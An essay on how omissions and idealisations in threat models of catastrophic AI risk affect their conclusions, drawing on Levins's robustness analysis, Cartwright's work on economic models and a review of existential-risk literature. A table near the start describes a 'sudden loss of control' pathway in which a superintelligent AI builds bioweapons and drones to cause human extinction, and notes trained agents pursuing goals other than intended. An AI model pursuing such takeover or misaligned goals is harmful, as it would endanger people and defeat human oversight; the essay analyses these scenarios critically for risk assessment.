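# Simplification in threat models of catastrophic AI risk: which omissions preserve the conclusion and which remove the mechanism

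## What a threat model is and how it simplifies

A threat model describes how a harm would come about, from the initial conditions to the final damage. It can be a set of equations, a flowchart or a few paragraphs of prose. Computer security engineers write threat models of networks and software, and researchers, companies and regulators now write them for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for catastrophic risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

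Nobody can stage an AI catastrophe as an experiment, so much of the case for or against worrying about one rests on threat models. Researchers simplify all of these models by leaving out people, institutions and physical limits, and often by assuming things they know to be false, such as that a single company builds the AI. The hard part of judging a threat model is telling the simplifications that don't affect its conclusion from those the conclusion depends on entirely.

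The term also has a narrower sense. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls the general activity "risk modeling" and usually reserves "threat modeling" for cases with an adversary who intends harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety framework, which likewise describes threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" could use AI to cause a catastrophe. Chin avoids the term because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, use the term more loosely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likens their "threat model" to what safety engineers call a hazardous event, meaning any event that can cause harm. A broad sense is more useful for catastrophic risk because it covers both a terrorist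 using a chatbot and an economy that slowly stops needing people.

### A chain from hazard to harm

Chin writes out six risks as chains with three links. The hazard is a potential source of harm, the event releases it, and the consequence is the damage.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | AI model with capabilities in this area | Release of a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
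| Cyber offence | AI model with offensive cyber capabilities | Cyberattack | Damage to critical infrastructure, broken supply chains, international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
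| Geopolitical | Destabilised geopolitical environment | Could be anything | International conflict and war |

Chin fills in the intermediate steps for biological weapons. A developer builds and releases a biological design tool. A malicious actor uses it to help design an agent, then produces and releases the agent, and people fall ill and die. This longer chain shows where people could intervene, which the three-link version does not. The developer can limit the tool's capabilities, and others can act later in the chain to make a pandemic less likely or less severe.

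Touzet and colleagues list what a well-formed scenario should contain: the initiating hazard, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order (including human actions), the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. The rows of the table contain little of this detail, and the geopolitical row contains the least because its event could be anything.

The row on sudden loss of control has a different gap. Chin takes the pathway from a work of fiction and remarks that people who argue for this risk rarely spell out the physical steps. They argue that catastrophe is the default outcome once a superintelligence exists. Their countermeasures are not building one or making sure it shares human aims. Both apply at the start of the chain, so the later steps matter less to them. This seems a fair defence for omitting those steps when choosing where to intervene, but it is a much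 weaker one when estimating how probable the catastrophe is.

The flowchart for gradual loss of control simplifies in another way: it reduces a risk that Chin classes as non-linear and the product of many interacting agents to a single route. Capable AI leads to widespread use, widespread use pushes people out of paid work, and people without work cannot afford to live. The flowchart omits taxes, welfare payments and elections, through which a society might keep its members fed, although Chin does propose that society act at this point to meet people's needs. Chin acknowledges that each pathway shows one scenario among many and has no probability attached.

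### Models, targets and a ball on a plane

The target of a model is the real situation that its users want to learn about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of engineers who use a 1:100 scale model of a ship to study the resistance the full-sized ship will meet in the water. They cannot multiply the model's resistance by a hundred, because the two resistances are related in a complicated, non-linear way that takes separate study to establish. Inferring a fact about the target from a fact about the model always requires a further argument about how the two are related.

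*Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) distinguishes two ways in which models depart from their targets. Abstraction leaves things out, but everything that remains is true. Idealisation treats the target as having features that it plainly lacks. For example, a description of a ball moving across a level plane is an abstraction if it gives the ball's position and speed but omits its colour and its owner's name. It is an idealisation if it treats the plane as frictionless, since every real plane has some friction. By Newton's first law, the ball on the frictionless plane never stops, because no force slows it.

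How much harm the false assumption does depends on what the model is used to predict. Suppose the ball starts at 2 metres per second and friction takes 0.1 metres per second off its speed every second. Until it stops, it has travelled 2*t* − 0.05*t*² metres after *t* seconds. Without friction, the distance is 2*t*. After one second the two answers are 1.95 and 2 metres, a difference too small to matter for most purposes. But the real ball stops after 20 seconds, 20 metres from where it began, so the frictionless model wrongly predicts that it will hit a wall 30 metres away.

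The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Laymon one account of when such reasoning is safe. On this account, conclusions carry over from an ideal case if real systems behave more like the ideal case as their conditions approach it. The ball's distance after one second meets this test because it gets closer to 2 metres as the plane gets smoother. Whether the ball ever stops fails the test, because the ball eventually stops if there is any friction at all and rolls forever only if there is none.

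In practice the line between abstraction and idealisation blurs. Godfrey-Smith points out that it is hard merely to omit friction from an equation, because dropping the term usually means imagining that there is no friction. The same can happen in prose. An author can describe a biological attack without mentioning vaccines or the police, but if the author concludes that the attack kills millions, that conclusion follows only if those defences are absent or fail. Philosophers disagree about what to call this kind of omission. Some, including the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, count it as abstraction even when the neglected factor is a relevant cause. The label matters less than whether the neglected factor would have changed the result.

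A mechanism is the set of parts and interactions by which a cause produces its effect, and it includes any factor that would change the result. In the biological case, it consists of design, production, release and infection, along with anything that interrupts them. Godfrey-Smith describes a typical mistake in which people pretend for simplicity that some feature of a system does not exist, find the shorter description useful, and infer that there is nothing more to the system.

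### Three ways a simplification can mislead

**A false assumption can create the apparent danger.** A girl usually leaves school at three and walks home in twenty minutes, but on Thursdays she has choir until five. Her father overlooks the exception, so when she isn't home at five on a Thursday, he concludes that something has happened to her on the way. His alarm comes entirely from that simplification, and he has no reason for it once he corrects the time.

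**An omission can hide the danger.** A woman with flu counts her paracetamol tablets and stays under the daily limit, but she doesn't count the paracetamol in the cold remedy she drinks at night, which takes her total over the limit.

Touzet and colleagues give a similar example from computer security. A simple risk model treats every phishing attempt (a fraudulent message meant to trick someone into giving up access) as independent, with the same chance of success. Real attackers learn from their failures. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 10%. If learning raises the chance per attempt steadily from 0.1% on the first to 1% on the hundredth, the chance of at least one success is about 42%. As with friction, leaving learning out of the model introduces a false assumption into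 the mathematics.

**An omission can remove a safeguard from the model.** A man who has left a tap running for half an hour into a bath that fills in fifteen minutes expects a flooded floor, because he has forgotten the overflow drain. If the drain carries water away as fast as the tap supplies it, the floor stays dry. But the drain may be clogged or too narrow, so he also needs to know how much water it can take. Similarly, anyone who adds a safeguard to a threat model of AI needs to know how often that safeguard fails.

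The father and the man with the bath overestimate a danger, while the woman with flu underestimates one. A single threat model can contain both kinds of error, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Finding an error also does not show that there is no danger, since the daughter could still have an accident on her way home from choir.

### Why realism is not enough

Every model is false somewhere, so calling a threat model unrealistic proves little by itself. Cartwright (2009), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, compares critics who attack economic models for unrealistic assumptions to someone who faults Galileo for rolling balls down a plane he had made as smooth as he could. Galileo smoothed the plane to see what gravity does when friction hardly interferes.

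Extra detail is no cure either. A model of the rolling ball that included its colour would be more complete and no more useful. Godfrey-Smith makes the general point that a description can be close to the truth and still be a bad idealisation for the purpose at hand, or far from the truth and a good one. So a simplification is harmless or harmful only relative to a conclusion that someone wants to draw, and with threat models that conclusion is usually one of the following:

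- **The harm is possible.** One pathway is enough, provided that its steps could all occur together in the real world. Chin's biological chain aims at this.
- **The harm is likely.** Now the barriers matter, and how often each of them fails, and how many people would try. Other pathways to the same harm count too.
- **The harm would be of a certain size.** This needs quantities, such as how fast a disease spreads and how quickly authorities respond. It also needs an agreed scale. Chin's example of a catastrophe involves several million deaths, but a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

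People can easily establish the first of these and then talk as if they had established the second. Touzet and colleagues see a version of this mistake in published risk estimates, which mostly measure what AI models can do. They argue that a capability is a source of risk. A test score is therefore an input to a risk model, and turning it into a probability of harm also requires facts about attackers, their targets and how the damage would happen.

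The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for companies that provide the most advanced AI models treats scenarios, risk models and estimates as separate steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on safety. Companies that sign commit to writing scenarios for each large-scale risk, then using them to model the risk, and then estimating the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate" or a range of numbers. An omission that is harmless in the scenario can make the estimate badly wrong, so it needs to be checked again at that stage.

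Philosophy of science offers two ways to examine a model's simplifications. The ecologist Richard Levins proposed changing a model's false assumptions to see whether the result still holds. Cartwright asks whether a model isolates a real cause or has its result built into its assumptions.

### What writers on existential risk leave unstated

In many threat models, the assumptions that most need such a test are unstated. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic writing on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its long-term potential. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic journals, and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, they had 81 left, and at least two of the three authors read each one.

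They found that almost none of the papers discuss material, institutional or economic conditions. Chips, data centres, training data, investment and politics hardly appear. Most papers treat AI as a stand-alone autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. Many move from AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or surpasses humans in all areas, without clearly explaining what AGI is or how it would arise. Probability calculations are nonetheless very common. One paper, by Turchin, puts the chance of AGI within a few years at 5% but assumes, without estimating a probability, that human-level AI will pose an existential risk as soon as it exists.

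Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are speculative worries, not plausible trajectories that policymakers must prioritize. But their evidence shows only that the papers give poor support for their conclusions, not that those conclusions are implausible. The few exceptions they single out also suggest that omissions can have opposite effects, so each needs to be checked separately. Thorstad argues that resource limits and the laws of physics will slow the growth of AI, so a model without them could overstate the danger. Leggett argues that a corporate system bent on returns to capital can already manipulate and control individuals, so a model without companies may miss a danger.

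The sample has limits too. The reviewers acknowledge that their search excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they say dominate this debate. The search also predates the more explicit pathway models of 2025.

Treating AI as an agent is a modelling choice. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Its goal is the outcome that its choices steer towards in varied circumstances. A reward function assigns a number, or score, to what the agent does or brings about, and developers can train an agent by adjusting it to score higher. The trained agent's goal may be something other than a high score or what its designers hoped the score would measure.

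## Levins's test: change the false assumptions and see whether the result survives

Population biologists in the 1960s, like writers of threat models now, faced more causes than anyone could put into one model. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) first considered copying nature faithfully, in perhaps a hundred simultaneous equations. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of quantities, some of which would take a lifetime each. Neither mathematicians nor the computers of the day could solve the equations, and even if someone did, the answer would be too complicated for anyone to understand. Faster computers have since made such equations easier to solve, but they have helped much less with measuring the quantities or understanding the answer.

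Levins thought that whether a simplification is legitimate depends partly on the question. Haldane, Fisher and Wright, the pioneers of population genetics, all assumed a constant environment, although they knew that environments change. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effects fall somewhere between those of constant selection at 0.001 and at 0.01, so the constant case was good enough. By 1966 biologists were asking how species adapt to changing environments, which they could not study with a model that held the environment constant.

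### Generality, realism and precision

A general model applies to many different systems, a realistic one has assumptions that match the processes under study, and a precise one specifies exact relationships or numbers. Levins argued that biologists cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at once, and he described three strategies they had developed in response.

Fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the quantities that matter for the short-term behaviour of one species, measured them fairly accurately and computed testable predictions. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism. They wrote general equations that gave exact results, as one does for a frictionless plane, and hoped the errors would be small or cancel out. Levins and his colleague MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises with another, or that a curve bends a certain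 way, so their predictions were comparisons, such as whether island species differ from mainland ones in a given direction.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that a modeller can sometimes improve a model on all three counts by adding a term to an equation. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) agreed that a poor model can improve in every respect. His claim was about good models, where a further gain in one respect usually means a loss in another.

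He also pointed out that extra detail can make a model less realistic. Plants need nutrients, and a model can represent "nutrients" as a single quantity. If a modeller replaces that quantity with zinc and magnesium, the model becomes more detailed but implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium don't matter. The same happens in a threat model if its author replaces "safeguards" with only a chatbot's refusals and the company's monitoring of its users.

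### A robust theorem about niches

Even a flexible model contains artificial assumptions, so a modeller can always doubt whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, so that, in his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He called a result a robust theorem if all the models gave similar results.

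Levins's example is about the niche, the range of conditions in which a species can live. He argued that species in uncertain environments evolve broad niches. A niche can be broad because each individual tolerates a wide range of conditions, or because the population contains several types suited to different ones.

Suppose, for example, that half of all years are wet and half are dry. A specialist plant leaves 2 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, while a generalist leaves 1.05 in either. Over one wet and one dry year, the specialist's line multiplies by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so it nearly disappears after a few such pairs. The generalist's line multiplies by about 1.10. But if the variation is in space instead, and each plant draws equally on wet and dry ground every year, the specialist averages 1.1 offspring a year and beats the generalist's 1.05.

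Levins reached the result with three models:

| Model | Environments | Fitness (success in surviving and reproducing) | Genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Two distinct kinds, extendable to more | Each type has a best environment, and its fitness falls away from there along the same curve as every other type's | Ignored |
| II | A continuous range | Every population has the same total fitness to spread over environments, in any pattern | Ignored |
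| III | Two distinct kinds | Each genetic type has its own fitness in each environment | One gene with two variants |

In Model I, an intermediate type does well if the two environments are similar enough for one individual to tolerate both. If they differ more, the intermediate type does badly in both, and a mixed population copes best with change over time.

Model II drops the assumption of identical curves and instead fixes a population's total fitness, *C*, over all possible environments. When conditions vary over time, the best way to distribute that total is *W*(*s*) = *C* × *P*(*s*), where *W*(*s*) is fitness in environment *s* and *P*(*s*) is how often that environment occurs. If 70% of years are wet and 30% are dry, the population should put 70% of its fitness into wet years. The niche is broader when the environments occur more equally often. Model II also falsely assumes that every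 environment is totally different from the rest, so that fitness in one contributes nothing to survival in another.

Both models calculate the best population without showing that evolution would produce it. Model III therefore adds inheritance, which limits the mixtures of types that a population can contain. The niche again broadens if the environment is varied enough, though not if one kind of environment is much more common than the other.

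All three models assume that, under uncertainty, selection favours the population with the highest product of fitnesses across environments, weighted by how often each environment occurs. This assumption is reasonable because the offspring of one generation are the parents of the next, so their numbers multiply. The assumptions of identical curves, a fixed total and no genetics are much less believable, and the result survives the removal of each. Later biologists have questioned whether the result is as robust as Levins thought, but the example shows the kind of robustness he was looking for.

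### A fragile theorem about growth rates

Levins contrasted this with a theorem that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. It can be derived from the logistic equation, a standard model of a population with limited resources:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*

Here *x* is the size of the population, *r* is its growth rate when resources are plentiful, and *K* is the largest population the environment can sustain. An undisturbed population settles at *K* whatever the value of *r*, so the theorem must concern populations that changing conditions keep moving away from *K*.

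Levins traced the theorem to the effect of *r* when the population exceeds *K*. Biologists intended a high *r* to speed up growth below *K*, but in this equation it also speeds up the decline from above *K*, which nobody had intended. If *K* is 1,000, a population of 1,500 shrinks at a rate of 375 a year when *r* is 0.5 and 750 a year when *r* is 1. Whether real species behave this way depends on how they use their resources.

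In 1965 Leigh had derived the same theorem from a quite different model, with many species of predator and prey and no *K*. The two models made different simplifications, but a high *r* speeds up the crash in both, so their agreement was poor evidence that the theorem holds in nature.

One small addition reverses the result. Suppose that outside predators remove a fixed proportion *p* of the population:

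d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K* − *px*

The population is steady when growth equals losses, so *r*(*K* − *x*)/*K* = *p*. If *r* is larger than *p*, this gives *x* = *K*(1 − *p*/*r*). With *K* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.2, the steady population is 600 when *r* is 0.5 and 800 when *r* is 1. The faster-growing species now has the larger population, because it replaces its losses more easily. Levins concluded that the theorem was interesting but that biologists could not assert it as a fact.

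### Sufficient parameters

Levins also gave an account of good abstraction. He used the term "sufficient parameters" for a small set of quantities that carry most of the important information about events at the level under study. Fitness is one, because genes affect an organism through countless bodily processes, but population geneticists need only their joint effect on survival and reproduction. Uncertainty is another, and it emerged from the work on niches. Changes over time, patchy habitats, scarce food and ways of hunting had similar effects on the niche because they all made the environment more or less uncertain.

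On this account, a modeller can leave out the details behind a quantity if situations with the same value of that quantity behave alike in the respect that matters. Levins acknowledged that a biologist who knows only that an environment is uncertain cannot tell whether it is patchy, changeable or short of food without a further model.

Capability is not a sufficient parameter for predicting how much harm people will do, although many threat models treat it as one. Two AI models with the same score on a biology exam can differ in whether they refuse dangerous requests.

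Levins also admitted that general models omit factors with large effects in rare cases. An ecologist studying how species typically behave can accept that omission, but it is a serious problem for someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because they are studying those rare cases.

### The Volterra principle

The best-known robust theorem comes from fisheries. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic declined and the balance of fish shifted towards predators. When fishing resumed, the balance shifted back towards their prey. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a model in which harvesting both groups favours the prey. Räz (2017) notes in *The Volterra Principle Generalized* that some critics disputed the statistics.

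Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through the model. Let *V* be the number of prey and *P* the number of predators:

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Prey multiply at rate *r* and predators die at rate *m*. The number *a* measures how readily predators catch prey, and each captured prey supports *b* new predators. The two populations cycle endlessly around averages of *m*/(*ab*) prey and *r*/*a* predators.

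A general pesticide kills both prey and predators, which lowers *r* and raises *m*. If *r* = 0.5, *m* = 0.2, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the averages are 200 prey and 50 predators. If the pesticide lowers *r* by 0.1 and raises *m* by 0.1, the averages become 300 prey and 40 predators. Prey increase even though the pesticide kills them, because their average number depends on the predators' death rate. Predators that die faster need more food to keep up their numbers, so the two populations balance with more prey.

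The model is unrealistic because without predators the prey would multiply forever. Weisberg adds a limit, *K*, on the number of prey. The endless cycles then disappear, so they were a product of the simplification, but the pesticide's effect remains. If *K* is 1,000 in the example, spraying raises the prey from 200 to 300 and lowers the predators from 40 to 28.

Atractor's *Another application* describes what looks like the same effect in Californian orchards. In the late nineteenth century, growers introduced a ladybird that kept a plague of scale insects under control. When growers tried to eliminate the scale insects with DDT in the 1940s, the pest's numbers rose.

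Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness and argue that the principle has them all:

- **Parameter robustness** means that the result holds when the numbers in a model change, such as the predators' death rate.
- **Structural robustness** means that it holds when the causes in the model change, for example when the modeller adds a limit on the prey.
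- **Representational robustness** means that it holds in a different kind of model. Weisberg and Reisman replaced equations for whole populations with simulations of individual animals.

In a threat model, changing the success rate of an attack tests the first kind, and adding a rival company or a regulator tests the second. Replacing the equations with a simulation of individual attackers and defenders would test the third.

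Representational robustness seems the most impressive of these because the models have the least in common. However, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, repeat a criticism two of them had made earlier, that modellers discarded a simulation that failed to show the Volterra principle in favour of a more sophisticated one that did. If modellers rebuild a simulation until it gives the expected result, its agreement with the older models adds little evidence for that result.

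Räz extended the structural approach by proving the principle for a whole class of models. The proof has two main conditions. The prey's growth rate per head must not rise as prey become more numerous, and each predator must catch more when there are more prey. The first condition can fail when the prey population is small, and then the principle can fail too. Weisberg and Reisman had required only that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators, so their version was too broad. Räz also notes that the proof applies to the point where the two populations balance. In one of Weisberg's models, where predators can become full, the populations keep cycling, so applying the result to their averages would still require showing that those averages lie near that point.

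### Can false models support a true conclusion?

Orzack and Sober's *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993) attacks the idea that agreement among models is evidence. If every model in a set implies a result, the result is true when at least one of the models is true, but it may be true or false when all of them are false. If nobody knows whether any of the models is true, their agreement doesn't show whether the result is true. Levins had recommended the method for models that everyone knows to be false, and on this argument, agreement among such models is not evidence for the result.

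Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, although a defender might compare the two. Two strangers who separately report the same number plate are unlikely to have made the same mistake, but models can easily share a mistake because modellers build them from shared parts. Rival models aren't logically independent either, since if one is true the others must be false. Orzack and Sober warned that the agreement may reflect something common to the models and nothing about the world, and Cartwright and other philosophers also doubt that robustness alone is evidence. Leigh's confirmation of the fragile theorem illustrates the problem.

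Levins answered that Orzack and Sober had left out the structure of his method. He divided each model into a core, *C*, which all the models share, and a variable part, *V*. If *C* implies the result when combined with each of *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, and these cover every admissible possibility, then *C* implies the result by itself.

For example, a woman leaves home at 8:50 to catch a train at 9:00. The station is 20 minutes away by bicycle, 25 by bus and 40 on foot. She can know that she will miss the train without knowing how she will travel. But if a neighbour could drive her there in five minutes, her list of options was incomplete and the conclusion doesn't follow.

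This is a good reply, though it is a larger concession than Levins suggested. If the list is complete and the core is true, one of the models is true, and Orzack and Sober already accepted the inference in that case. If the list is incomplete, Levins claimed only that confidence should grow as the list covers more of the plausible range. That seems reasonable for assumptions whose alternatives people can list, such as whether one company or several build an advanced AI. It is less convincing for assumptions made for mathematical convenience, because every version on the list may be false.

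Levins also denied that his test was a substitute for observation. Modellers use observation to choose the core and the plausible alternatives, and later to test their predictions.

Weisberg develops this into a procedure. The modeller looks for a result that a varied group of models share, finds the structure in them that produces it, and works out what that structure represents in the world. The modeller then checks which disturbances break the link between structure and result. This yields a conditional statement that, other things being equal, the result follows if the structure is present. Weisberg holds that support for this statement comes from the past success of the same mathematics in representing populations, not from the agreement of the models. Anyone who applies the statement to a real case must still show that the structure is present there and that nothing overrides its effect.

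McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 that whether a model implies a result is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know it and would learn nothing from the derivation. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. A modeller might reasonably suspect that the Volterra principle holds only if the prey have nowhere to hide. Deriving the principle from a model in which prey can hide removes that suspicion, and it should raise the modeller's confidence that the relation between predators and prey is responsible for the result. Lehtinen accepts that this gain is not in itself empirical evidence. Houkes and colleagues report a general consensus that robustness alone does not show a result to be true of the world. They add that even defenders of robustness, such as Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, require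 the core assumptions to be reasonably realistic.

### What the test can establish

Levins's test shows more when a result fails than when it passes. One plausible change that reverses a result is enough to show that the core does not imply it, without independent models or a complete list of plausible changes. Researchers also learn from the failure what to investigate. After Levins added predation to the logistic equation, the useful question was how many species lose a steady share of their numbers to outside predators. The original theorem might still hold for species that do not. Similarly, a threat model whose conclusion depends on a single company building the AI may be correct if that happens.

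Passing the test is less informative, and how informative it is depends on the core assumptions and the range of alternatives tried. Ecologists can check a prediction by spraying an orchard. Nobody can run a comparable test of a prediction of human extinction, so the core assumptions themselves need supporting evidence, such as experiments on how AI systems behave and records of how companies respond to warnings.

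Counting the models that agree does not help if they all share the same doubtful assumption. If fifty papers predicted catastrophe but all treated AI as a stand-alone agent, as most of those in Bareis and colleagues' review do, their agreement would show little about AI systems that depend on companies for chips, electricity and money. To test the assumption, someone would have to notice it and then build a model without it.

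## Cartwright's test: does the model isolate a cause or build in its result?

Modellers often share a doubtful assumption because none of them can derive a result without it. Cartwright has studied such assumptions in physics and economics. She asks what purpose an assumption serves, whereas Levins would change it. The assumption may exclude other causes to isolate the effect of one, or the result may follow from the assumption itself.

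### Galilean idealisation and capacities

Philosophers call the removal of disturbing causes Galilean idealisation. The smooth plane in Cartwright's defence of economic models is an example. An economist removes such causes on paper by assuming a country has no foreign trade while studying its labour market.

Galileo's method works only if gravity makes the same contribution even with friction and air present. Cartwright calls a cause's stable power to make such a contribution a capacity. For example, gravity pulls an 80-kilogram skydiver down with a force of about 785 newtons. After several seconds, the air pushes up with equal force and she stops speeding up, but gravity still pulls just as hard. A physicist who had studied falling only in a vacuum would know gravity's contribution exactly but would get her speed badly wrong.

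A model that isolates one cause therefore supports a claim about that cause's contribution. Predicting what will happen also requires the other contributions and a rule for combining them. In mechanics, the rule is to add the forces. Nobody has a rule for combining a company's wish to release a profitable AI model with its fear of lawsuits, and there may not be stable contributions to combine. In *Models*, Cartwright (2010) warns that it takes a great deal of varied, independent evidence just to establish that a factor has a capacity.

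### Pissarides's model of unemployment

Smoothing the plane removes a cause, but economic models usually also contain false structural assumptions about which agents exist, what they can do and in what order they act. These assumptions can constrain the model so tightly that the result comes from them rather than from the cause under study. Cartwright calls this overconstraint.

In *The limits of causal order, from economics to physics*, Cartwright (2002) works through a 1992 example from the economist Christopher Pissarides. Pissarides asked whether unemployment can prolong itself. People out of work lose skills, so employers expect less profit from hiring and open fewer jobs, and unemployment stays high after its original cause has gone.

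Cartwright lists sixteen assumptions in the simplest version of the model. These do most of the work:

- Each worker is in the job market for exactly two periods. In every period there are *L* young workers and *L* old ones.
- Each job lasts one period, and then the employer has to fill it again.
- A worker produces 2 units, except that an old worker who was unemployed in the previous period produces 2*y*. If *y* is less than 1, unemployment destroys skill.
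- Jobs and workers meet at random, and the unemployed are as likely to meet a job as anyone else.
- Workers and employers bargain over wages, which here means that they split the output equally.
- Opening a job costs 1/*k*, even if nobody fills it. Employers open jobs for as long as they expect to profit.

Pissarides showed that the probability that a worker finds a job in one period depends on that probability in the previous period if workers lose skills, but not if they keep them.

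The derivation is short. All the young workers have full skills, and so do the old workers who had a job last period, who make up a fraction *f*ₜ₋₁ of the old. An employer makes a profit of 1 from a worker with full skills and *y* from one without. The average profit on a filled job is therefore

*A* = [1 + *y* + (1 − *y*)*f*ₜ₋₁]/2

Employers fill 2*Lf*ₜ jobs in total. They stop opening new ones when the cost of all *J*ₜ jobs equals the profit from the filled ones, so *J*ₜ/*k* = 2*Lf*ₜ*A*. Substituting for *A* gives

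*J*ₜ = *kLf*ₜ[1 + *y* + (1 − *y*)*f*ₜ₋₁]

Multiplying this out gives an expression containing the product *f*ₜ*f*ₜ₋₁, and Cartwright identifies getting that product as the trick of the derivation. If *y* = 1, the product disappears and the past no longer matters.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that *k* = 2 and *y* = 0.5, and that *J* jobs and 2*L* workers produce 2*LJ*/(2*L* + *J*) matches. Then *f*ₜ = 1 − 1/(*kA*), and about 41% of workers find a job in normal times. If a crisis cuts this share to 10% for one period, it rises to 35% in the next period, 40% in the one after and then 41% again. Without skill loss, the normal share would be 50%, and it would return to that level immediately after the crisis.

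The mathematics is correct. Cartwright objects that the model needs what she calls "hyperfine-tuning" to produce even this modest result, which fixes neither the level of unemployment nor how long it lasts. Small changes to the model can remove the effect. If the government sets the number of jobs, *f*ₜ depends only on that number and the number of workers, so a bad year does not affect the next one however much skill people lose. The effect also vanishes if the wage of someone who has lost skills falls by the full amount of the lost output, because employers then make the same profit on every worker.

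By contrast, the result depends little on the formula for matches. It holds for any formula in which each extra job adds some matches but fewer than the one before, provided that employers open any jobs at all.

So some of the structural assumptions are easier to defend than others. One is that employers open jobs for profit and bear part of the cost of lost skills. This is arguably part of the mechanism Pissarides had in mind, and economists can check whether real employers behave this way. Another is that working life lasts two periods, which describes nothing real and is there to keep the algebra short. Pissarides relaxed some assumptions in later versions, such as the assumption that all workers search for jobs in the same way. But Cartwright argues that each version had to be carefully arranged in its own way to yield a similar product.

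Cartwright thinks economists have this trouble because of the concepts they use. In physics, "force" is an abstract concept with an exact relation to mass and acceleration, *F* = *ma*. Physicists get exact results from it, but only for situations that fit one of a few standard descriptions, such as two masses a certain distance apart. Economists use everyday concepts such as skill and employment, which apply almost everywhere but have few exact relations to one another, so hardly anything follows from them until the modeller adds structure. Economists therefore need special circumstances to derive a result, but they don't want the result to depend on those circumstances. AI threat models have the same problem, because "capability", "control" and "goal" apply to many systems but no law connects them.

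### Nomological machines

Cartwright believes that regularities in the world depend on structure, just as results in models do. She calls this structure a nomological machine, meaning a stable arrangement of parts with known capacities that together produce regular behaviour. The solar system is a natural one, and people build others, such as factories and courts. Without a machine, she argues, it makes no sense to ask about laws or probabilities. Suppose six balls drop into a bucket. The probability that another bucket ten feet away will rise by six inches is defined only if something connects the two. On this view, an economic model is a blueprint for a machine, and its results hold where the world contains a machine of that design.

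She applies this to a dispute about Sri Lanka, a poor country that spent heavily on health care, education and food vouchers and had unusually high living standards for its income. Some economists tried to test whether the spending was responsible by estimating a single equation for developing countries in general, in which one number gives the effect of social spending on living standards. Cartwright calls this method "crazy", because nobody had shown that these countries share an economic structure that could produce one such number. She prefers the approach of the economist Amartya Sen, who looked for different causes in different countries. Sen argued that growing exports reduced poverty in South Korea by creating jobs, but in a country with rapid investment, an educated workforce and a government that controlled the banks.

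Evidence for a threat model may therefore not carry over from one setting to another. How software companies respond to security flaws depends on a particular arrangement of customers, courts and competitors. A secret military AI project has none of these, so the companies' record is weaker evidence about how such a project would respond.

Cartwright also argues that "the probability of 6% inflation in the UK next year" makes sense only relative to the institutions that would generate it. By that standard, anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe should be able to describe the arrangement of companies, governments and AI systems that would generate that probability. A forecaster can reasonably reply that the probability only expresses confidence and needs no such arrangement, but then the number cannot count as a measured frequency. Cartwright accepts that her wider claim, that exact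 science covers only limited patches of the world, goes beyond the evidence.

### Parables and fables

A model can isolate a real cause and still leave its lesson unclear. Cartwright used to compare models to fables. A fable describes particular events, such as a race between a tortoise and a hare, and its moral applies far more widely. But a fable usually includes its moral, and Cartwright now thinks most models are closer to parables, which need an interpretation from outside.

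One of her examples is the biblical parable of the labourers in the vineyard. The owner hires some men at dawn and others an hour before the end of the day, and pays each of them a penny. Someone who knew only these events could read the story as a defence of an employer's right to pay what he likes or as a lesson about God's generosity.

The lesson of Pissarides's model could likewise be any of the following:

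- If workers have two-period careers and all the other assumptions hold, losing skills prolongs unemployment.
- Losing skills while unemployed tends to prolong unemployment.
- Anything that deteriorates when idle makes a slump last longer.

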